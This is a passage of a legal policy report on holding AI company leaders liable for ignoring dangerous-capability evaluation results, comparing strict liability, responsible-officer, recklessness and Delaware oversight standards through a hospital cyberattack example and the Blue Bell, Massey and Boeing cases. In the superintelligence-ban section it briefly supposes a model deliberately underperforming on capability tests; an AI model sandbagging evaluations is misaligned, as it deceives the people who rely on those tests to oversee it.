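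In October 2026, *Fortune* published an appeal by an investor in AI companies to hold AI leaders personally liable. The investor could lose money if such a law slowed those companies down, which makes the appeal more credible, but might also gain if the law mostly hurt those companies' rivals.

### Paying without fault

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the September hearing to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft in October, would also make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the Act as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

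The most detailed text is Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the campaign group wrote for any state to adopt. It declares developing the most capable AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category for things that remain very risky even when people do them carefully. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that reaches any of these levels:

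- 100 deaths, or 500 people substantially injured or ill, from a single event or over twelve months
- property damage of more than $1 billion over twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The two deaths in the running example fall far short of the first level. The families would have to argue that the hospital was critical infrastructure. That argument might succeed for a state's only major trauma centre, but probably not for an ordinary hospital. Ohm's suggestion would cover both patients even if the hospital was not critical infrastructure.

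If the harm did qualify, the company's liability would be the same in variants A, B, C and D. The families would need to show only that the model caused the harm, not that anyone had read the report or that a delay would have helped. The report would still be useful for showing that the bill covers the model, since the bill applies only to models capable of causing harm on this scale, and a dangerous-capability evaluation is an obvious way to prove that capability.

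The bill might also make a chief executive personally liable. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, evaluating or releasing models, but not board members without that authority. A chief executive who decides when models are released seems to fit. The drafters may have meant only parent companies, since they use the same phrase elsewhere for parents and subsidiaries. A court would have good reason to adopt that narrower reading. Each developer is liable for all of the harm, so under the broader reading even a careful chief executive could owe a billion dollars.

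Another clause cancels contracts that require anyone other than a developer to cover the developer's liability. It is meant to stop AI companies from passing the cost to their customers, but read literally, it would also cancel the companies' insurance. That would hurt victims, who need somebody able to pay them.

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in tort, though not for serious crimes, but worries that it would deter useful work. The law has mostly reserved strict liability for activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has very broad benefits. Defenders can reply that the bill doesn't forbid anything, and that a developer who expects a model to earn more than the harm it causes can still release it and pay the damages. This reply is weaker when most of the benefit goes to other people, because the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive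 only part of the benefit. For the very worst disasters, liability may deter too little, because the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay.

Strict liability also does not single out a leader who ignored a warning. The model bill preserves other legal claims, so victims could still seek punitive damages over variant A, but they would have to prove fault in the usual way.

### A prison sentence for building superintelligence

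The most severe penalty proposed is up to 20 years in prison for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is in a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Sanders was planning a bill to stop AI companies from developing superintelligence and to pause AI development more broadly.

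The crime would be building the system, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that it had hurt anyone or that its builders had been careless. But Slabe notes that the Supreme Court presumes a crime requires some fault when the penalties and stigma are severe. Because the offence could carry 20 years in prison, a court would probably require proof that the defendant knew what they were building, unless Congress had clearly ruled that out.

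An evaluation could supply that proof, because a chief executive who read that a model outperformed human experts at nearly everything, and then ordered more training, would find it hard to claim ignorance. In the running example, however, the model failed on 14 of 20 networks. It is clearly not superintelligent, so the chief executive would not commit this offence by ignoring the report.

The ban's weak point is that "superintelligence" has no agreed meaning, and people facing 20 years in prison are entitled to know what is prohibited. Congress could give fair warning by defining the term using scores on specified tests. But if a model deliberately underperformed on those tests, its low score might protect a leader who had good reason to distrust the result, unless a prosecutor could prove wilful blindness.

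## The standards compared on the same facts

No jury has decided whether an AI executive is guilty of ignoring a test result. The closest evidence of how the standards differ comes from Blue Bell, Massey Energy and Boeing, where a single disaster led to cases under more than one standard. This report compares these companies because their outcomes differed, so the comparison can't show how often outcomes differ.

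### Paul Kruse of Blue Bell

After the 2015 listeria outbreak, Blue Bell agreed to plead guilty to two misdemeanours for distributing contaminated ice cream and to pay $19.35 million, part of it to settle civil claims over sales to federal facilities. The Department of Justice also charged Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, with seven felonies for allegedly hiding from customers what the company knew. Prosecutors said he told staff to remove products from shops without explaining why, and to blame an unspecified machine problem if a customer asked.

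A grand jury indicted Kruse in October 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *US v. Blue Bell Creameries; US v. Paul Kruse (related)* (2023). At his trial in August 2022 he faced five counts of fraud and one of conspiracy. The trial ended in a mistrial after the jurors deliberated for four days without agreeing, as Food Processing's *Ex-Blue Bell CEO Avoids Jail for Deadly 2014 Outbreak* reports. Prosecutors had a second trial date in April 2023 but accepted a guilty plea to one misdemeanour instead. Kruse admitted shipping contaminated ice cream between 1 January and 13 March 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Ex-Blue Bell boss Paul Kruse strikes plea deal* (2023). He paid a $100,000 fine and did not go to prison.

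To convict Kruse of fraud, the jurors had to agree that he meant to deceive customers. The misdemeanour, under the same food and drug law used against John Park and the DeCosters, requires no proof of what the defendant knew. The prosecutors gave up a charge that could have meant years in prison for one that carried a lighter penalty but was almost certain to succeed.

The shareholder suit in Delaware, *Marchand*, is about whether Kruse knowingly neglected food safety. He could have done so for years before 2015 and still have told customers the truth that year, or he could have lied to them without having knowingly neglected safety. At the trial in February 2026, Vice Chancellor Cook concentrated on complaints by the US Army, a large customer, about sanitation in the company's plants (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026)). Kruse described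 regular staff meetings, monthly board meetings and an "open door" policy for managers with concerns. That evidence could help show in Delaware that he was trying to run a reporting system, even a poor one, but it would hardly matter in a fraud trial.

Most oversight suits that get this far settle with insurers' money. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) presents the case as a lesson in the risks of carrying too little directors' and officers' insurance. A leader's insurance may therefore matter as much as the evidence in determining whether a court ever judges the leader's good faith.

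### Don Blankenship of Massey Energy

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had cited the mine for more than 500 violations in 2009, many involving ventilation and the build-up of coal dust. Don Blankenship, the chief executive, received daily reports of the citations.

Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and to defraud the regulators, and with lying to investors after the explosion about Massey's safety record. In December 2015 a jury acquitted him of the felonies and convicted him only of conspiring to violate safety standards wilfully, a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to the maximum of one year in prison and fined him $250,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 and approved a jury instruction that treated reckless disregard of the safety rules as wilfulness.

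At Stewart Parnell's trial over contaminated peanut products, prosecutors won convictions for lying to customers and kept the deaths out of the case. Blankenship's jury rejected the charges about lies but convicted him over the mine safety rules. Those rules are detailed, and breaking them wilfully is a crime whether or not anybody dies, so the prosecutors did not have to prove that the violations caused the explosion.

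Massey's shareholders seemed to have one of the strongest cases ever brought against a Delaware board. They alleged that Blankenship dominated the board, "knowingly flouted" safety law and chose to put miners at risk to save money. Zurn called the facts of their case "extreme" in her 2026 ruling on Boeing. But a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, bought Massey in June 2011, and the right to sue Massey's former leaders passed to Alpha. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claims in 2017 because they no longer owned Massey shares. It also rejected their attempt to recast part of the case as their own claim rather than the company's.

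So the dismissal did not depend on whether Massey's leaders acted in bad faith. An AI developer weakened by a disaster would be an obvious takeover target, and its leaders could escape a derivative suit in the same way unless the buyer chose to sue them.

### Mark Forkner of Boeing

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided what training pilots would need. Prosecutors alleged that in late 2016 he discovered that MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, operated at much lower speeds than those officials believed, and that he did not tell them. He wrote to a colleague that he had lied to the regulators "unknowingly". The officials left MCAS out of their report on pilot training, and the software later played a central part in both crashes.

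Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation.

In the same month, the Court of Chancery approved the $237.5 million settlement of the first oversight suit against Boeing's directors, so no court decided whether they had acted in bad faith. Boeing had agreed in January 2021 to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation. The agreement said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. In September 2022 Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million to settle civil charges that he had negligently misled investors about the plane's safety. He did not admit or deny the charges.

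Prosecutors therefore tried only one individual over the crashes, a pilot who didn't design the software and had no power to ground the fleet. He was the person who talked to regulators, and he was charged with deceiving them. The people with authority over the aircraft faced only civil cases, which ended in payments without a finding on what they knew.

A similar split appeared after the 2024 door plug accident. The oversight claims failed, but federal claims that Boeing's leaders misled investors survived a motion to dismiss. It seems easier to plead that a leader said something misleading about safety than that the leader knowingly neglected it.

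None of the felony charges against Kruse, Blankenship or Forkner led to a conviction. Kruse and Blankenship were convicted only of misdemeanours, under food and mine safety laws. No such law covers the invented AI developer, so a prosecutor in the hospital case would have to start with the kind of serious charge that failed against all three men, and would have no lesser safety offence to fall back on.

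### The five variants

The table below applies each standard to the running example, in which the chief executive releases a model after three days although it scored 6 against a threshold of 5. The responsible officer column shows the result if Congress had made it a misdemeanour to release a model over a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, and courts applied the *Park* test. The last column shows the result if a legislature had enacted Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm, with a harm threshold low enough to cover two deaths. That offence applies to the company, not its leaders.

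| Variant | Criminal recklessness | Responsible officer (supposed statute) | Injury suit against the chief executive | Oversight suit against the chief executive | Failure to prevent harm (supposed; company only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the report and overruled it | Conviction possible but difficult. Decided by whether a delay would have saved the patients | Conviction likely. Decided by the power to delay the release | Families have a good chance. Decided by causation, on the lower civil standard | Probably fails, unless the release broke the law or the board was kept in the dark. Decided by bad faith | Conviction likely. Decided by whether releasing after three days was reasonable |
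| B: a manager stopped the report | Acquittal likely. Decided by lack of awareness | Conviction likely on a strict reading, uncertain if negligence is required. Decided by whether the missing result was noticeable | Uncertain. Decided by whether a careful leader would have asked for the result | Fails against the chief executive, possible against the manager. Decided by who knew | Conviction likely. Decided by the lack of a reliable route for bad results |
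| C: ordered no written results | Uncertain. Decided by what the chief executive suspected when giving the order | Conviction likely. Decided by the order itself | Families have a fair chance. Decided by whether the order was careless and caused the release | The best chance of the five. Decided by whether the order was meant to block bad news | Conviction likely. Decided by the missing records |
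| D: ordered a fix that failed | Acquittal likely if the belief in the fix was honest. Decided by whether anyone retested | Conviction likely on a strict reading. Decided by whether the safeguards were adequate | Uncertain. Decided by whether it was reasonable to release without a retest | Fails unless the fix was a sham. Decided by good faith | Uncertain. Decided by whether the fix was a reasonable precaution |
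| E: overruled the report, no harm | No manslaughter, endangerment possible. Decided by whether the risk was substantial | Conviction likely, as in variant A. Harm is not an element | No claim. Nobody was injured | Almost certain to fail. Decided by the lack of a loss to the company | No offence. Nobody was harmed |

These are predictions, and the ones about oversight are less certain than they look. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that Delaware courts have issued no final decision applying the oversight duty to failures in governing AI.

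Variant A probably strikes most people as the worst conduct, but of the three existing standards, only the injury suit offers a good chance of holding the chief executive responsible. Even then, the company or its insurer would probably pay. A derivative suit would have better prospects if the release broke California's SB 53, because the shareholders could say the chief executive knowingly caused the company to break the law. In a summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Robert Rhee treats such knowing lawbreaking as a different form of bad faith from an oversight failure, with Massey as the example. A plaintiff using that theory would have to show that the chief executive understood the release was illegal, but not that they ignored a reporting system.

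The standards differ most on variant B. The chief executive knew nothing, so neither recklessness nor bad faith could be proved, but the executive would be convicted under a strict responsible officer law. People's views of variant B are a fairly good guide to which kind of standard they will prefer.

Most of the row for variant D could be different if the team had rerun the evaluation after the fix and the model had scored 1. The recklessness case would fail, the families would struggle to show carelessness, and the company would have good evidence of reasonable precautions. But the chief executive could still be guilty under a strict responsible officer law, because the safeguards proved inadequate.

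### Proving what a leader thought

Of the five standards, recklessness and the oversight duty depend most on evidence of the leader's state of mind. A breach of the oversight duty is harder to prove, because safety reports record dangers but rarely show that a leader neglected the job.

Kruse's hung jury suggests that cases that depend on inference are hard to win, but Blankenship's conviction shows that prosecutors can win when warnings arrive daily and the leader replies to them. An AI chief executive makes far fewer release decisions than a mining company gets citations, so a prosecutor would have less of a pattern to show. But each decision is more important and more likely to leave a record, such as the written reasoning that OpenAI's governance framework requires.

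The responsible officer standard requires much less evidence, and the company's organisation chart and release log would prove most of the case. Negligence falls in between, since the families need evidence of what the chief executive did and what a careful chief executive would have done, but don't need to prove what the chief executive privately believed.

### Asking a jury about a test score

Jurors would also have to interpret the score. By the usual statistical standard, 6 successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The score is good evidence that the model is not harmless, because a model that beat 10% of networks would score 6 or more only about once in 90 tests. But it is weak evidence of which side of the threshold the model is on, because a score of exactly 6 is less than twice as likely from a model that beats 30% of networks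 as from one that beats 20%.

Lay jurors in drug and car cases regularly hear evidence this complex, with experts on both sides to explain it. Jurors in the hospital case would also have an advantage over those in *Grimshaw*, the Ford Pinto case. The developer had already said which score it considered dangerous, so the jurors would not have to choose a threshold themselves.

Estimating the risk of death from the score is harder, because it depends on guesses about attackers and safeguards. Recklessness requires that estimate. A responsible officer law could avoid it by making the offence depend on the score and a list of required safeguards, but chance would then play a larger part in who is guilty. A larger test would reduce the role of chance. With 100 networks and a threshold of 25, a model whose true rate is 20% would reach the threshold in about 13% of tests instead of 37%, and one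 with a rate of 30% would miss it in about 11% instead of 24%. A legislature attaching criminal penalties to a score would be wise to require a larger test, or a repeat of any result near the threshold.

Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries, so a judge would hear the case alone, which helps with technical evidence. But the judge would probably never decide what the score means, because the first issue would be whether the leaders were trying to do their jobs.

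### Acting before anyone is hurt

Only reckless endangerment and the supposed responsible officer statute apply in variant E. The other standards apply only after an injury or a loss, which makes them much weaker against rare disasters.

Under one set of made-up figures used earlier, releasing the model carries about a 3 in 1,000 chance of killing a patient. If that were right, for every chief executive who released a model like this and later faced a manslaughter charge, about 332 others would have made the same decision with no consequences. If a death were certain to lead to a conviction and ten years in prison, the expected sentence at the moment of release would be about 11 days.

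A rule that applies before harm avoids this, but someone has to find the breach. After a death, victims' families, journalists and investigators look for what went wrong. In variant E, the only people who know about the ignored report may be the staff who wrote it and the executive who overruled them. Food and mining regulators deal with this problem by sending inspectors into warehouses and mines. Without an inspector who can demand the test results, the offence in variant E would rarely be enforced. SB 53 can also apply before anyone is hurt, but its fines fall on the company, and proving a breach of the framework may require internal evidence.

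### Fair warning

A chief executive convicted under one of these rules might reasonably object that the law didn't make clear what was forbidden. The objection is weakest when the standard is recklessness, because the defendant knew of the danger and went ahead. It is stronger when the law requires "adequate" or "reasonable" safeguards and engineers still disagree about what those are.

Relying on the company's own framework for that warning would expose leaders of a developer with a strict framework to a greater risk of liability than leaders of one with a vague framework. That would be unfair to the more careful company. It would be better for a regulator to set a minimum standard for all developers.

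Another way to give leaders warning is to punish them only after an official notice. Park had received two letters from the Food and Drug Administration, and Massey had received hundreds of citations, so neither Park nor Massey's chief executive could claim to be unaware of the rules. A statute could make it an offence to release a model after a regulator has told the company in writing that its safeguards are inadequate. This would be fair to the chief executive, but it might not seem fair to the patients. A mine can collect citations for years before it explodes, whereas a dangerous model may kill people on its first release, before a regulator has sent any notice.

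### Control over what happens next

The law already lets luck affect sentences a good deal. A drunk driver who kills someone gets a much longer sentence than one who hits a wall. This partly answers the objection that a chief executive's years in prison should not depend on a stranger's choices, given that the executive does not control the customers who use a model and may not be able to predict what an agent will do with it.

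The stronger reply is that the chief executive controls the release, and that the test concerned exactly what a stranger might do with the model. In variant A, nothing outside the company forced the three-day schedule. The reply is less convincing in variant D, where a leader who ordered a fix from competent people and had it retested has used most of the control the job gives them. Convicting them anyway under a strict rule punishes them for the result. A law could limit the role of luck by making release without the required safeguards the main offence and treating any deaths as a reason for a heavier sentence.

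### Judging a decision after the disaster

People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked participants about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against winter flooding near a drawbridge. Some participants judged the decision in advance, and 24% of them thought a flood was likely enough to justify the expense. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Telling participants about the bias and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

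Unlike participants in an experiment, a real jury hears days of evidence and deliberates as a group. But if the effect were similarly large in court, it could decide a close case. The injury suit and the failure-to-prevent offence are the most vulnerable to it, because jurors in both must judge after a disaster whether precautions were reasonable. Recklessness should be less vulnerable, since it depends on what the defendant believed at the time. But jurors can infer awareness from what a reasonable person would have understood, and a risk will seem more obvious after it has killed two people.

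To avoid judging in hindsight, Delaware judges mostly decline to second-guess directors' decisions. The Boeing ruling repeats the principle that courts presume directors acted in good faith even if things "turn out poorly in hindsight". This approach protects careful leaders from unfair blame, but it also protects careless ones.

The facts of variant A offer a better safeguard. The safety team recommended waiting eight more weeks before anyone knew there would be an attack, so a jury can give weight to its warning without relying on hindsight. The defence would want to argue that safety teams often ask for delays, and that the prosecutor has picked the one warning that came true. A judge should let the defence show the jury the earlier warnings, but they may prove less than they seem to. If each release carried a 3 in 1,000 risk that someone would die, a company could ignore ten good warnings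 in a row and still have about a 97% chance that nobody would die.

### Many hands

A release involves testers, managers, executives, directors and the customer who uses the model. Under criminal law, several people can each be fully guilty of the same offence, as *Park* recognised. It can seem arbitrary to single out one person when everyone contributed a little, but that objection applies better to damages, which courts have ways to divide between defendants.

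The more serious worry is which of them the prosecutor will choose. At Massey, a security chief at the mine got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents, and an executive at another of the company's operations got three and a half years for helping to warn miners of inspections. Blankenship got one year. The two subordinates had committed felonies that were easy to prove, while the law treated Blankenship's conduct as a misdemeanour. Prosecutors often start with subordinates to get evidence against the people above them, and the executive implicated Blankenship when pleading guilty. The strategy makes sense, but it can leave junior people with the longest sentences.

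A safety lead at an AI company who softened a report under pressure from the chief executive would be easier to convict of deception than the chief executive. Safety leads write the reports, deal with regulators and sign the assessments, so their names are on the documents. Forkner was in a comparable position at Boeing.

A safety lead who recommended a delay and was overruled doesn't meet the *Park* test, which requires authority to prevent the violation, because the chief executive could reject the advice. A statute could state this explicitly and make a written objection sent to the final decision-maker a complete defence, unless its author hid or falsified something. In variant A, that would clear the safety team and leave the chief executive exposed to liability.

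The case is much harder when the safety lead has a veto, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears to. The veto makes the officer responsible for what they approve, but the chief executive may be able to dismiss an officer who uses it too often. Exempting the officer from liability would make the veto a formality. It seems fairer to keep the officer liable for knowing approvals, require the board's consent to dismiss them, and make it an offence for the chief executive to pressure them into signing.

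## How each standard affects what staff report and leaders ask

If the law punishes only leaders who ignored a danger they knew about, a chief executive has a reason not to learn of dangers. In variant A of the hospital example, the chief executive read the report and overruled it, and a prosecutor could charge them with manslaughter. In variant B, a manager stops the same report before it reaches the chief executive, and the charge probably fails. A chief executive who understands this may come to prefer managers who stop reports.

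### A model of the choice not to ask

A small model illustrates how strong this incentive could be. A purely self-interested chief executive is deciding whether to ask for a safety report on a new AI model. If the model is safe, the report costs nothing, so only the case where it is dangerous matters. Five quantities determine the choice:

- *h* is the chance that a dangerous model causes serious harm once released.
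- *S* is what the leader personally loses if a court holds them liable.
- *C* is what a delay costs the leader.
- *a* is the chance of liability after harm if a report is on file.
- *b* is the same chance if nobody requested a report.

A leader who doesn't ask will release the model and lose *hbS* on average. A leader who asks learns of the danger and then either delays, losing *C*, or releases anyway, losing *haS* on average, whichever loss is smaller. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if *hbS* is at least as large as the smaller of *C* and *haS*. Dividing by *hS* gives the condition that *b* is at least the smaller of *a* and *C*/(*hS*).

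Suppose *h* is 5%, *S* is $100 million, *C* is $2 million and *a* is 50%. With a report on file, releasing the model would cost the leader $2.5 million on average, which is more than *C*, so they would delay. Without a report, their expected loss is $5 million times *b*. If *b* is below 40%, that loss is less than *C*, and the leader does better by not asking.

A pure knowledge standard puts *b* near zero, so heavier penalties do little to make leaders ask for the report. If *b* were 2%, *S* would have to reach $2 billion before a self-interested leader would ask. Punishing informed leaders more reliably can even make leaders less willing to ask. If *a* were 30%, a leader who had the report would still release the model, but would be willing to ask for the report once *b* reached 30%. Raising *a* to 50% would make an informed leader delay the release, but a self-interested leader would then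 not want the report until *b* reached 40%.

So a law meant to make leaders ask has to raise *b*, and the standards differ a lot in how much they raise it. Wilful blindness raises it only for leaders who already think a bad result highly probable, as *Global-Tech* requires. Negligence raises it more, because failing to ask can itself be careless. On a strict reading of *Park*, the leader is liable with or without the report, so *a* and *b* are about equal and asking never leaves the leader worse off. Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm could push *b* above *a*, since missing records would hurt the defence, but it would apply only to companies.

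Delaware's oversight duty raises *b* for leaders who set up no reporting system, but *S* is small. Shapira (2021) writes in *A New Caremark Era* that corporate decision-makers practically never pay personally. If insurance reduced *S* to $5 million in the example, the leader would lose only $250,000 on average even if liability were certain, and would release the model whatever staff reported.

The model leaves out prison, which nobody can insure against and many executives would pay a great deal to avoid. It also leaves out the benefits of a report, which might identify a cheap fix or, if it finds no problem, give the leader a good defence. Staff may also send the report whether or not anyone asks for it.

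Reputation is missing too. Shapira argues that oversight suits hurt leaders mainly by making public who knew what and when. By 2016, a year after its listeria outbreak, Blue Bell was again the fifth-largest ice cream maker in the United States. Press coverage turned against the company later, after shareholders used its internal documents to argue that the board had ignored food safety. But leaders worried about their reputation aren't clearly better off asking about risks, because the public may judge a leader who ignored a warning more harshly than one who never received it.

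Conscience could change the answer. A leader who would give up $40 million to avoid having caused the patients' deaths loses another $2 million on average by releasing a dangerous model, and would ask for the report even if *b* were zero. But this assumes that people feel just as guilty about harms they chose not to find out about.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment in which Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this. Each participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When participants could see these figures, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

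Other participants initially saw only their own payments. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, in which case option A was better for both of them. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. When the stranger would lose from option A, only 37% of participants chose the fair option, half the share when everyone could see the stranger's payments.

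Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants open one of two folders, so that finding out took the same effort as not finding out. This ruled out the explanation that some people just couldn't be bothered to click. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of participants chose not to know. Only 54 students took part, half of them as the strangers, so these figures are rough.

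A much larger analysis, *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller effect. It combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters provided the information. This is consistent with people looking for an excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves.

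A chief executive deciding on a release may feel more pressure to ask about test results than the participants in these experiments did, because the executive isn't anonymous and the staff who ran the tests know who asked about them. But the executive may also have more reason to avoid asking, since participants were protecting a dollar and the executive may be protecting an eight-week lead over a rival. The experiments also can't show how people behave when they could go to prison. They do suggest that lawmakers shouldn't count on conscience to make leaders ask. Most participants chose to look, however, so lawmakers also shouldn't assume that every leader will avoid bad news.

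Another explanation, which Spiekermann developed with a co-author, is that some participants may sincerely believe that fairness demands less of them when they are uncertain. If many executives think this way, a clear legal duty to read the safety results before a release might work by correcting this belief as well as by frightening them.

Vague rules can provide a similar excuse. In another experiment he describes, one player could split $10 evenly, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Of the players making the offer, 81% considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of those receiving it. A chief executive who decides whether a model has "really" crossed a threshold is in a similar position to the players making the offer, and may sincerely believe whichever interpretation allows the launch.

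### Too many warnings

Staff who fear liability may instead report everything. In variant B, the manager who stopped the report could face a *Park*-style prosecution, or a charge under a California law on concealed dangers if legislators extended it to AI. The safe course for that manager is to pass on every odd result.

Suppose testers notice 200 anomalies in a year, four of them serious. If they report the ten most worrying, including those four, an executive can study each one. If they report all 200 and the executive has time to study only 20, picked at random, there is about a 65% chance that those 20 include none of the serious ones. Both sides can still say afterwards that they did their job, because the testers reported the danger and the executive can plausibly deny having noticed it in such a long report.

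In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn refused to treat every report as a red flag, so directors needn't fear thorough reporting. But they also have little reason to ask for shorter reports, since a warning in a routine update is less likely to count against them.

A rule that clears any safety lead who objected in writing would have the same weakness, because a prudent safety lead would object to every release. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting only objections that identify a result, the harm it suggests and what the leader should do. The safety team in the hospital example met that standard if it cited the score of 6 against a threshold of 5, explained the danger of network attacks and asked for eight weeks. A company could also require staff to rank their warnings, and the law could protect anyone who ranked them honestly but wrongly.

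Shapira is more optimistic about paperwork. After *Marchand*, the Blue Bell ruling, law firms told boards to set up systems to keep them adequately informed of compliance risks, and to record their discussions properly. One lawyer told him that directors used to leave documentation to the lawyers but were now asking how to do it well. He accepts that good records can be kept just for show, but cites research suggesting that keeping them makes people less likely to neglect an issue.

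His argument depended partly on shareholders being able to obtain directors' private emails, and Delaware's 2025 amendments made that much harder. Boards still have a reason to keep tidy minutes, but now have less reason to worry about what directors write to one another between meetings.

### Sending results through lawyers

A company that wants to know about a danger without creating evidence of it may involve its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a tester could still have to testify that the model beat 6 of 20 networks. But a memo to the company's lawyer explaining what the score meant and why the team wanted to wait might be privileged, even though it could be the best evidence of what the chief executive understood.

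In the model, privilege lowers *a*, because a jury may never see the report. If *a* fell from 50% to 10%, a self-interested leader would be willing to ask for the report once *b* reached 10%. After reading it, they would release the AI model, because release would cost $500,000 on average and a delay would cost $2 million. So privilege may make leaders more willing to ask about dangers but less likely to act on them.

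Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their research on teenagers to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ruled that privilege did not protect the documents, under an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

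Courts disagree about how far the crime-fraud exception goes. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that it did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's ruling because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had urged the court to reverse her. That test is demanding, so the decision doesn't mean the appeals judges agreed with her.

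There is a good case for keeping some privilege, because lawyers can't tell a chief executive that a release would be illegal unless staff can describe the danger to them frankly. Using lawyers to change what the research says is much harder to defend, because then even the chief executive may not get the true result. An AI company could avoid this by sending the original test report directly to whoever decides on the release and asking for legal advice in a separate document.

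### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that liability after the fact can discourage developers from looking for dangers at all. A company that tests its product carefully can present that testing as proof of reasonable care. But the test records may also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Companies that make toxic substances have long faced the same incentive not to test. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, partly because regulators in other dangerous industries can penalise companies that don't test.

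Recent cases give the argument some support. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta in March 2026 was the second in two days, after one in New Mexico (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how Meta hired social scientists to study its effects on users, partly to show that it took the risks seriously, and how their findings then hurt the company in court. Similarly, OpenAI's later and better tests of GPT-4o in long conversations now help the Raine family's case. An AI company's lawyer could easily conclude that optional research is legally risky.

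One reply is to make frontier AI developers strictly liable, like people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. An essay in Noema proposes this and would add punitive damages, because ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company. If courts awarded punitive damages without considering what the company knew, *a* and *b* would be equal and the company would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

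Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at best partly solve the problem. Under the usual rules, evidence of fault would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more costly to the company. He gives the example of a developer that could either offer a model over the internet, where it can log what customers do, or publish it for anyone to download. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the downloaded version, so fear of lawsuits could push the developer towards publishing the model, which is more dangerous. Under negligence, publishing it without a good reason would itself count against the developer.

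Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs who have to prove negligence uncover a company's internal deliberations, and he quotes a finding that the resulting harm to reputation deters companies more than the damages they pay. The public learns about existing documents this way, but the risk of exposure could make companies more reluctant to write new ones.

The law can also punish companies and their leaders for failing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they caused. After certain catastrophes, he would also consider making officers and directors personally liable if their company hadn't hired credible outsiders to investigate the relevant risks periodically, or if it lacked a safety precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

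These ideas would raise *b* directly, but they have gaps. Two deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe. The chief executive in variant A could also escape the first kind of personal liability by hiring excellent investigators and then ignoring them, so it would need to be combined with a rule that punishes ignoring a warning. The second kind would give leaders a useful reason to ask what safeguards their rivals have.

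Ramakrishnan doubts that any version of after-the-fact liability can remove the problem. He wants the law to require testing and to let independent experts check it before anyone is hurt. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, so his argument has less force there. California has also moved in his direction. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a bill that would have assigned liability for harm.

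His worry seems most serious for tests that no law or framework requires, such as open-ended research into a danger nobody has yet defined. A developer can easily decide not to fund that research, whereas it can't quietly skip a cyber evaluation that its published framework promises.

### Protection for staff who report

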